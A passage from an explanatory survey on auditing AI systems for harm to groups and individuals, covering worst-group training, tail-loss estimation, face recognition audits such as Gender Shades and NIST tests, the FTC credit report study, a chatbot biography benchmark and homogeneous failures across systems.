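| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy was 11 to 41 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff if the groups were made up of people.

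The method failed at first because large neural networks can memorise their training data, and once a model gets every training example right, no group has any loss left to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% whether the researchers trained for the average or for the worst group. Training for the worst group helped only when they also kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. Low training loss on a rare group is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate on new examples from that group. If this also holds for language models, a model that closely fits the few pages about an obscure person may still describe that person incorrectly.

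Sagawa and colleagues needed to know which group each training example belonged to. A year earlier, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) had presented a method that doesn't use group labels. It minimises a quantity similar to the tail average, but squares the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold, so the largest losses count even more. The paper proves that this quantity is an upper bound on the average loss of every group above a chosen size. The bound can be loose if a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses, because the method then concentrates on those few. That is a drawback when the aim is to protect demographic groups, but it is close to what is needed to find badly treated individuals.

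The paper mainly addresses a feedback loop. If a speech recogniser works poorly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, the company collects less of their speech, and the next version works even worse for them. In a simulation with two groups that started out equal, ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds. The alternative training method kept accuracy at about 80%.

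Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems built from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers retyped tweets using the systems and rated the experience. Under the new method, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 among workers given tweets in African-American English, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The experiment is only suggestive, since the researchers assigned the dialects to workers and simulated how the user base would change. They call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, partly because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered from historical bias.

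### Estimating the tail from one outcome per person

An evaluator often has only one outcome for each person. A model recommends a dose of a drug, and the dose turns out to be close or far off. A large error may mean that the model is generally bad for patients like this one, or it may be bad luck. Li and colleagues separate the two by estimating each person's expected loss, given a set of attributes Z that the evaluator chooses:

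1. Split the people into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a second model to predict a person's loss from Z.
3. On the second half, find the fraction α with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions.
4. Add the mean difference between the actual and predicted losses of those people.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The correction in step 4 brings the estimate close to the actual mean loss of the people for whom the second model predicted the highest losses. Because those predictions don't use the people's own outcomes, no one is included in this group just for having had bad luck.

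Under technical conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly, and the evaluator can attach a confidence interval. The finite-sample error bound gets wider as the subpopulation gets smaller. It scales with 1/α, so it is 20 times as wide for the worst 1% as for the worst 20%. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is fundamental.

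They applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. On data from 4,788 patients, a simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, including for small subpopulations. But the average loss doesn't show how poorly all four models did on the worst 5%, roughly 240 patients, where losses were up to six times the average.

A second test used satellite images, which models had to sort into 62 types of building and land use. Li and colleagues compared four models with similar accuracy on images from before 2014. One called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, a network trained on a vast collection of captioned images, did much better on the estimated worst subpopulations. The CLIP model also did better on images from 2016 to 2018. The difference was largest for Africa, where all four models did worst.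 The CLIP model's loss there was 3.08, against 4.46 for DenseNet IRM. Choosing between the two by the tail estimate would have selected the better model without any of the later data. The test covered only one dataset and four models, so it doesn't prove that tail estimates generally predict future performance.

The method can find only the differences that Z captures. If Z doesn't help predict losses, the method assigns everyone the same expected loss, and the tail average equals the overall average.

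### Limits on guarantees for individuals

The highest observed error rate for any one person is mostly noise when there are few observations per person. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 1% for each of 1,000 people, and an evaluator checks 20 independent claims about each. By chance, about 17 people will have at least two errors, and there is a better than even chance that someone will have three or more, an apparent error rate of at least 15%. The tail average for the worst 1% has the same problem if the evaluator calculates it directly from these observed rates. It would be about 10%, ten times the true figure. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the worst ten people using one set of answers and measure their error rates on a fresh set.

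Collecting fresh answers doesn't correct wrong labels. If the evaluator's record for one person describes a namesake, all 20 true claims about that person may be marked false every time. One such mix-up raises the maximum error rate to 100% and adds about ten percentage points to the tail average for the worst 1%. Training has a similar weakness. Hashimoto and colleagues note that corrupted or malicious data can look just like a badly served minority, and they leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist such data.

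Mathematics also limits what any method can guarantee for each person. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Standard methods can ensure that 95% of these ranges are right on average, without any assumptions about how blood pressure depends on the patient's characteristics. But the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older ones. A patient would want a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like them. Earlier work had shown that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. However much data the doctor has, the next patient may differ from everyone in it, and the drug may work differently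 for that patient.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee, such as 95% accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. At most 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one such subgroup, they are at most 5% of it. But these ranges would be much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Evaluators can get more useful guarantees by restricting the subgroups in advance, for example to patients who resemble each other. Multicalibration's guarantee is achievable because it also restricts the subgroups.

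These theorems concern ranges for a numerical outcome, but *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes similar results that have been proved for averages. A person's error probability is such an average. Later methods achieve more by adding assumptions or accepting approximate guarantees.

### One judgement or many

The impossibility result does not apply to cases that come up repeatedly, an exception that matters for chatbots. A bank, by contrast, usually decides on a loan application once, and if it lends the money, the applicant either repays or defaults. That single outcome doesn't show how often the decision would have been wrong. The evaluator has to infer the error probability from other people, and the inference is only as good as the assumption that they are similar to the applicant.

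An evaluator can ask a chatbot the same question about the same person 100 times. If three of the answers contain a false accusation, the estimated probability of one is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. This estimate requires no data about other people and no similarity measure. With enough answers about each person, the evaluator can calculate the tail average directly from these rates, without the second model that Li and colleagues need.

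The estimate holds only for the question and model version that the evaluator tested. A chatbot may answer "Who is Jane Smith?" harmlessly but defame her when asked "What was Jane Smith convicted of?" Repeating the question also doesn't show how the chatbot treats people outside the sample. If a chatbot defames 1% of a large population, an evaluator has to sample about 300 people at random for a 95% chance of including at least one victim.

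Some decision systems judge the same person many times, such as a filter that screens every post someone writes. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) addresses this case by setting a constraint for each individual over many classification problems. Its guarantees extend to new individuals and new problems. A chatbot that makes many claims about each person fits the same pattern.

### Total harm or priority to the worst-off

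The choice of α is partly ethical. When α is 100%, the tail average is the ordinary average, so minimising it minimises total harm. As α approaches zero, only the worst-off person counts. Hashimoto and colleagues and Li and colleagues both appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group.

The best argument for minimising total harm is that everyone's harm should count equally. Giving absolute priority to the worst-off can impose large losses on many people for a small gain to a few. An example from Hashimoto and colleagues illustrates this. A model must use a single number for two groups, a majority with 90% of the people, centred at −1, and a minority with 10%, centred at 1. Each person's loss is their distance from that number. If everyone sits exactly at their group's centre, choosing −1 gives each person in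 the minority a loss of 2 and everyone else a loss of 0, for an average of 0.2. Choosing 0 gives everyone a loss of 1, which halves the minority's loss but makes the average five times as high.

Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst-off by asking what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy, a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi, a critic of Rawls whom Hashimoto and colleagues cite, used the same thought experiment to argue that people should assume an equal chance of each position, and so would choose the highest average welfare. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) uses it to justify a family of fairness measures based on social welfare functions from economics. People's choices behind the veil depend heavily on how much risk they think it reasonable to take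 with their whole life.

The best argument for priority is that harms and benefits to different people don't cancel out. A dentist who loses her practice over an invented fraud conviction gets nothing from the accurate biographies of 999 other people. Barber and colleagues make a similar point about patients, who take no comfort in someone else's precise prediction balancing their own inaccurate one. Priority is also easier to defend when protecting the worst-off burdens others only slightly. Users lose some convenience when a chatbot won't discuss private citizens' criminal records, but that loss is hardly comparable to a ruined career.

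Part of the dispute is about how harm grows with the number of errors about one person. If it grows with the square of that number, System A does 200 × 1² = 200 units of harm and System B does 10 × 20² = 4,000, so someone who cares only about total harm would also prefer A. But the first false accusation may do most of the damage, because later ones add little harm to a reputation that is already ruined. If harm grows with the square root, B does about 45 units and A still does 200, so B has the lower total. Someone who cares only about the total therefore needs evidence about how reputational damage accumulates before choosing between the systems. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off people can prefer A on either assumption, because B's victims are worse off than A's in both cases.

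Li and colleagues show how an evaluator can combine the ordinary average with the tail average in a single weighted score, rather than commit to either view. With equal weights and a tail of 1%, System A scores 3% and System B scores 50.5%. Publishing the two averages separately is even better, because readers can then apply their own weights.

Both views also depend on who counts in the population. Rawls thought that giving priority to the worst-off would make a society stable because minorities would have reason to support it. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, badly served users can at least leave. The dentist may never have used the chatbot that defames her. If so, she can't leave, and the company's data on its users won't include her loss. Neither the average nor the tail average will include it unless the evaluator counts the people a chatbot describes as well as the people who use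 it.

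## Audits that compare error rates between groups

The best-known group audits test software that analyses faces. The software's answers are easy to check, because two photographs either do or don't show the same person. Auditors usually compare error rates by race or skin type, sex and age.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female. They first found that 80% and 86% of the people in two existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin. A system could do badly on darker-skinned women and still score well on sets like these.

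They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). This choice gave a wide range of skin types, and all six parliaments had a high share of women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker.

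In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that each system mislabelled. (The paper describes this figure as one minus the positive predictive value, but the numbers fit together only as shares of each group.)

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
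| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of each system's errors. This gap is too large to be due to chance. The set contained about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence interval for IBM's 34.7% error rate on them runs from about 29% to 41%.

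Image quality was a more serious concern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analysing the 437 South Africans separately, since their portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and covered the widest range of skin types. In that group, Microsoft's system mislabelled 24% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, so differences between the countries' photographs don't fully explain the result. Darker skin may not be the direct cause either, because it may be associated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

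Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether naming the companies had an effect. All three had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had narrowed from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The error rate for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, so worse performance for them does not explain the narrower gaps.

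Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the same month. That makes it plausible that publicity pushed the other three companies to improve. But nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

### Face recognition

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people often cited studies of gender labelling as evidence against face recognition. Their study, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from border crossings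 and from applications for visas and immigration benefits.

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person.

Most operators use one threshold for everyone. If an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of unrelated East African women than to pairs of unrelated Eastern European men, the same threshold produces more false matches among the women. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that hold the false match rate fixed and compare only false negatives, because this hides the difference in false matches.

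"Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects", a 2019 NIST report, found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On photographs from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asians. On US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women had higher rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

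One group's error rate can be many times another's and still be low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example from the NIST study in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but the trade association stresses that neither exceeded one in a thousand.

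A low false match rate is less reassuring when a system makes many comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. A search that separately compared a Black woman's photograph with those of 10,000 other Black women would produce about ten false matches at a rate of 0.1%. The equivalent search for a white man would produce about one, because the rate for white men is lower. An operator could reduce both numbers with a stricter threshold, but the system would then miss more true matches.

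NIST now publishes group results for each algorithm in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The comparisons pair people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and the two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. The tables list each algorithm's rates for the best and worst groups, the ratio between those rates, and several measures of spread.

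Reporting only the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's could encourage developers to make the system less accurate for the best group. If the worst group's rate is 100 in a million and the best group's is 1 in a million, doubling the best group's rate halves the ratio but protects nobody. NIST also reports the worst group's rate, so readers can tell whether the people most at risk are any safer.

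### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had linked a surveillance image of a shoplifter to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the shoplifter only on video then picked Williams out of a photo line-up. In 2023, after another false match, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

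A false match rate would count each of these as one error, the same as a false match that a clerk notices and discards. The rate doesn't show who was harmed, or whether the harm was a few seconds' delay or a night in jail.

It may not even apply to police searches. Grother and colleagues say that investigators often set the threshold to zero, so that the software always returns a fixed number of similar faces, such as 50. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are wrong. The share of such searches that return a wrong person is therefore 100% for every group, so comparing groups reveals nothing. The result then depends on how well a person reviews the candidates. They cite evidence that people are often bad at this, and that their accuracy depends on their own race and sex as well as on those of the people in the photographs.

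To estimate the risk of wrongful arrest, an auditor would need to know how many searches the police ran, how many led to an arrest, and how many of the people arrested were innocent. Without the number of searches, the auditor can't tell from a list of known cases whether a group suffers more wrongful arrests because the software misidentifies its members more often or because the police search for them more often. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches.

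### Designing an audit

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the many decisions an auditor makes before calculating any error rates, using face analysis as the main example.

An auditor first has to choose a goal, such as establishing whether a gap exists or looking for its causes. The auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. Race strongly affects people's lives, but it is a social category that differs between countries, and an auditor who infers it from a photograph may get it wrong or cause offence. Skin tone is easier to observe but less informative about discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type partly because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones.

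Choosing data for an audit means trading cost against control. An existing dataset is cheap but may include very few people from a rare group. Photographs from the web can fill that gap, but they are usually used without the consent of the people in them. Records from a system already in use are realistic but may not show which group each person belongs to. Collecting new data from paid volunteers solves most of these problems, but Barocas and colleagues note that only well-resourced organisations may be able to afford it.

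Test data can also leave out earlier failures. A system can't recognise a face it hasn't detected, so a test that uses only detected faces misses any difference between groups in detection. The 2018 follow-up to Gender Shades left undetected faces out of its error rates.

A gap in error rates may also come from other differences between the groups. In the 2019 NIST study, Asian faces had a higher false negative rate than Black or white faces on some images, but this may have been because the time between the two photographs differed. An auditor can hold such factors constant, but doing so can hide a real problem. For example, a test that used only well-lit pictures would miss the particular difficulty software has in detecting darker-skinned faces in poor light. Testing each group under a range of conditions is more informative but requires much more data. Mainly for this reason, Barocas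 and colleagues regard most well-known group audits as exploratory. Such audits can uncover a likely problem, but they don't conclusively establish the size of a gap or its cause.

An audit's findings also depend on which errors it measures and how it compares them. When face recognition controls an office door, a false negative locks out an employee and a false positive lets in an intruder, so an audit that measures only one of these errors could miss most of the harm to the people affected by the other. The same two error rates can also give different impressions depending on whether the audit reports their difference or their ratio. If the false negative rate is 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, the gap of nine percentage points may sound modest, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be locked out.

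Who runs the audit affects both its depth and its credibility. A company can test its system before release and examine each component, but it often keeps the results private. Outsiders are more credible, but they can usually see only the system's output. The people in the test data often have no say, and some might object, because a dataset that records group membership can be misused. This would be a serious concern in an audit of false accusations by chatbots, where the test set could become a list of private citizens with their ethnicity and any criminal convictions.

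### Small groups

If a system makes 2 errors among 50 people in one group, its observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. If it makes 6 errors among 50 people in another group, the rate is three times as high, but the interval, about 5% to 24%, overlaps the first. An auditor needs about 1,500 people to measure a 4% rate to within one percentage point, so doing this for 50 groups would take about 75,000 people.

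Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, get more out of small samples by combining information from different groups. A small group's own average is unbiased but noisy. Using the overall average for every group is stable, but it assumes away the differences that the audit is meant to find. SureMap takes a weighted compromise. A simplified version of it is

estimate = w × (group's observed rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

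In this formula, n is the number of people in the group, σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, and τ² is the variance of the groups' true error rates. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, which makes σ² about 0.09, and the groups' true rates typically differ from it by 3 percentage points, which makes τ² 0.0009. For the group with 2 errors among 50 people, w is one third and the estimate is 8%. For a group with 200 errors among 5,000 people, w is 0.98 and the estimate is 4.1%, close to the observed 4%.

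The full method also uses the attributes that groups share, so the estimate for older Black women draws on results for other women, other Black people and other older people. It weights these results to minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates expected squared error from the audit data itself. The auditor therefore doesn't have to set aside part of an already small sample.

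In one test, the language model Llama 3 70B predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and Khodak and colleagues estimated its error rate by race, sex and age from samples of different sizes. SureMap's estimates were closer to the rates in the full data than the other methods' estimates, especially for small groups. The test shows that SureMap works on a language model's yes/no answers, but it did not cover what a model writes about real people.

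The method can also use summary results from other organisations that have tested the same system, so they would not have to share data about individuals. In an experiment that treated 50 US states and territories as separate organisations, the resulting estimates typically had half the error of simple group averages.

The drawback is that the method biases its estimates towards equal error rates. With the same assumptions as before, a group with 10 errors among 50 people has an observed rate of 20% but an estimated rate of only about 13%. If the group's true rate is 20%, the method has hidden part of the problem. Khodak and colleagues warn that this can make a system look fairer than it is, and they tell auditors to examine confidence intervals as well. The method also assumes that the noise in each group's average is roughly normal, which suits common mistakes better than rare, severe ones.

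### Gaps that remain with unlimited data

Even a perfectly measured gap can be misleading. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, each person has a single measurement, which could be a medical test score. The chance of illness depends on the score in the same way for everyone, and is 27% at a score of −2 and 50% at 0. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but they centre on −2 in a low-risk group and on 0 in a high-risk group. The most accurate possible model predicts illness whenever the score is above 0. These results follow from the simulation's settings:

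| | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who are ill | 28% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 60% |
| Ill people whom the model detects | 4% | 60% |

No model that uses only this score could be more accurate for either group, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make the model worse for the low-risk group. Because accuracy is worse for the high-risk group and detection is far worse for the low-risk group, an auditor who saw these figures might well conclude that the developers had neglected one or the other, depending on the measure. A hospital could detect more illness in both groups by choosing a lower cut-off, but this would also produce more false alarms.

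As a remedy, Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing each group with similar people from the whole population. To assess the low-risk group, the auditor weights everyone by the probability that a person with their score belongs to that group. The weighted population then has the same distribution of scores as the group. Its accuracy is also 72%, so the scores explain the entire gap. If the two accuracies differed, group membership would carry information about illness that the score does not.

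They also tried this on California census data. Differences in age, education, occupation and similar characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in predicting who earned over $50,000 than of the gaps in predicting who had public health insurance.

The auditor must choose the right variable to match on, which requires a view about causes. If the illness produces the score, as with a symptom, and the groups differ only in how common the illness is, the auditor has to match people on whether they are ill. The comparison can also miss a bad model. In the simulation, a model that classified every patient as healthy would show no difference between groups, because it would fail equally often for everyone with the same score. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

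A gap in error rates can do harm even when it has an explanation. NIST points out that poor lighting can raise the false negative rate for darker-skinned travellers. If an audit compared only travellers with images of similar quality, the gap would shrink or disappear, but the border gate would still reject the same people. Similarly, a chatbot could invent crimes more often for members of one group because less has been written about them. Comparing people with similar amounts of published text might account for the whole difference and help the developer find the cause, but the chatbot would still have accused the same people.

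## Audits that follow individual people

A per-person audit samples people, checks what a system says or decides about each one, and reports how the errors are spread across them. If the sample included any of the ten people System B called criminals, the audit would find them whether or not they shared a recorded attribute. A study of credit reports, done before chatbots, is a good model for this kind of audit.

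### The credit report study

Three national agencies keep credit files on about 200 million people in the United States. Banks, debt collectors and courts supply the data, and lenders use it to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Congress ordered a study of the files' accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), released in February 2013, gave the main results.

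The agencies drew a random sample of 200,100 people from their databases. Commission staff wanted about 1,000 participants whose credit scores matched the national distribution. Pilot studies had attracted too few people with low scores, who are more likely to find errors in their files. Staff therefore sent proportionally more invitations to people with below-average scores and offered them $75 to take part, compared with $25 for everyone else. They sent 28,549 invitations and recruited 1,001 usable participants. The response rate was 3.9%.

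Each participant then went through the same process:

1. A researcher obtained the participant's reports from the three agencies and went through them with the participant by phone.
2. If they found a possible material error, meaning a mistake of a kind that can affect a credit score, the researcher prepared a letter disputing it for the participant to sign and send. Examples include a missed payment that never happened and an account that belongs to someone else.
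3. FICO, the company behind a widely used credit score, recalculated the score as if the agency had corrected every disputed item.
4. After at least eight weeks, the researcher obtained new reports and recorded what the agencies had changed.
5. If an agency had made only some of the changes, FICO recalculated the score using those alone.

FICO made its calculations on a saved copy of the original report, so that ordinary later changes, such as a new balance, would not affect the comparison.

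| Outcome | Participants (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant disputed a possible material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Agency changed the report in response | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score rose enough to reach a better risk tier for car loans | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

The share of people with an error falls from 26% to 5% as the definition of harm gets stricter. It also depends on what counts as confirmation, and only 97 people (9.7%) had every disputed item changed. According to a Federal Trade Commission press release, one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points. That is about four participants, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1%. A sample of 1,000 people is big enough to measure common errors, but it provides little information about the rarest and most damaging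 ones.

The risk tier is a useful measure of severity because it is tied to the interest rate a lender is likely to offer. The number of points is less informative, since a single point can move someone into a different tier, while a 25-point difference in the middle of a tier may change nothing. An auditor of chatbots could similarly ask whether a false sentence would change an employer's decision, although no formula like FICO's exists for this.

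The same data can also seem alarming or reassuring depending on whether one counts people or reports. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a handout on the Utah legislature's website, puts "97.8%" beside the finding that 2.2% of reports had an error that could change the price of a loan. The Federal Trade Commission led its press release with the 5% of consumers who had such an error, and its chief economist called the numbers "eye-opening". In PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, an industry spokesman called the number of errors and their impact small. Both percentages are right, but the figure per person is closer to what borrowers experience because lenders often combine a person's three reports. At a rate of 5.2%, about 10 million out of 200 million people would have such an error.

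An earlier study funded by the credit reporting industry shows the limits of an audit that doesn't follow individual people. It recruited 2,338 participants, but 62% looked at only one of their reports, so it gave its results per report. In that study, 0.5% of reports moved to a different risk tier, compared with 2.2% in the commission's study, though the two studies defined the tiers differently.

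The commission's study also has gaps. Of the 262 people who disputed something, 56 got no change and 109 got only some of the changes they wanted. A rejected dispute does not prove that the report was right, so the figures for confirmed errors may be too low. Participants mostly disputed negative information, so the study missed errors in their favour. This matters less for estimating harm than for estimating overall accuracy. The low response rate is more worrying. The commission found that participants were similar to people who had ignored the invitation on most factors that might affect a credit score, and it expected any bias to be modest.

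### One researcher's biography

People can also audit what chatbots say about them at almost no cost. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave language models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every answer himself. Monperrus, a software researcher, considers himself a good test case because he is not widely known, has no known namesakes and can say for certain what is true about his life.

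Thirteen models made no errors. The other twenty each made at least one, with Grok 4 making nine and the open model gpt-oss-20b making ten or more. (Monperrus gives 29 models in the abstract, but the full table lists 33.) Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 none, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made none and the later Gemini 3 Pro preview made four. Monperrus ran these queries between April 2025 and February 2026, so the ranking does not describe current models.

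A raw count of errors favors models that write less. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, which was about eight times as long. Six of the thirteen error-free models used phrases like "I don't have", so some of them may have scored zero partly by abstaining. Monperrus would also have had to count the correct claims to get a per-person error rate.

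The benchmark also has no severity scale. Models got the year of his doctorate wrong, said he belonged to research groups that don't exist, and credited him with prizes he never won. None of the errors he lists is an accusation of wrongdoing, and several are flattering.

Monperrus then tested whether a language model could do the checking. He gave five models a list of all the false claims he had found and asked them which ones appeared in each biography. The best, Gemini 3 Pro preview, had an F1 score of 0.93, which combines its precision (the share of flagged errors that were real, 0.99) and its recall (the share of real errors that it flagged, 0.88). GPT-4o mini scored only 0.29. This task was easier than the one an auditor usually faces, because the models only had to match text against known false claims. A model working this way could not catch a new false claim, because it would not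 be on the list.

The benchmark uses one person and one prompt, so it can't show how errors are distributed across people. Monperrus is also better documented than most private citizens, because researchers publish their work. He has shown that people can check their own biographies quickly and in detail, and a larger audit could ask many volunteers to do so.

Three models dated his doctorate to 2007 instead of 2008, and three listed a European Research Council grant he never received. A user who compared two models with the same error could have taken their agreement as confirmation.

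### When every system fails the same person

Systemic failure occurs when every available system gets the same person wrong. The credit study contains signs of it. The 399 reports that agencies corrected belonged to 206 people. If those reports had been spread randomly among participants, about 35% would have had at least one, but only 21% did. One likely reason is that most large banks send their data to all three agencies, so a bank's mistake can appear in all three of a customer's reports.

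Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this kind of clustering by comparing how often systemic failure happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

A value of 1 means systemic failure is as common as it would be if the systems failed independently. Higher values mean the systems tend to fail the same people. The paper illustrates the measure with two systems and four people in two groups.

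| Person | Group | Case 1: system 1, system 2 | Case 2: system 1, system 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 1 | wrong, wrong | wrong, right |
| Angelique | 1 | right, right | right, wrong |
| Bob | 2 | wrong, wrong | wrong, right |
| Bernardo | 2 | right, right | right, wrong |

In both cases each system fails half the people, so the expected rate of systemic failure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In case 1 both systems fail Alice and Bob, so the observed rate is 0.5 and homogenization is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. In case 2 one system works for each person, so the observed rate and homogenization are both 0.

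A group audit can't tell these cases apart, because each system has a 50% error rate in each group in both cases. A group version of the measure, which multiplies the failure rates within each group, is also 1 in both. But every system fails Alice in case 1, while at least one works for her in case 2.

Bommasani and colleagues trained separate models on US census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Homogenization calculated by racial group was close to 1, which suggests that the three models failed people almost independently, but it was consistently higher when calculated person by person. The researchers point out that even an intersectional audit may miss people whom several models fail, unless each group contains only one person.

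They also tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people more often. Training the models on the same records generally increased this homogenization but left error rates almost unchanged, so an auditor looking only at accuracy would have missed the increase. Starting from the same large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

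The ratio can mislead when error rates are very low or very high. If three systems each fail 1% of people and their failures are independent, all three should fail the same person in one case in a million. If all three actually fail one person in 10,000, the homogenization ratio is 100, although few people are affected. If two systems each fail half of all people, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if they fail the same half. Auditors should therefore publish the observed rate of systemic failure as well as the ratio.

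Bommasani and colleagues argue that the harm has a threshold, which a job applicant crosses when every employer rejects them and they have nowhere else to apply. They accept that rejection by every employer can be justified, for example if the person wants to practise law but has not passed the bar exam. False accusations fit this account less well, because a single popular chatbot can ruin a dentist's reputation even if every other chatbot describes her correctly. Systemic failure makes her situation worse, because a sceptical patient who consults a second chatbot gets no correction, but the damage may start with the first.

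### Commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for systemic failure in commercial products. They used data from Chen and colleagues, who had run the same test items, drawn from eleven datasets, through commercial services each year from 2020 to 2022. The services came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. Three labelled emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three classified reviews as positive or negative.

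The table covers five of the datasets. The expected rates and the ratios are calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
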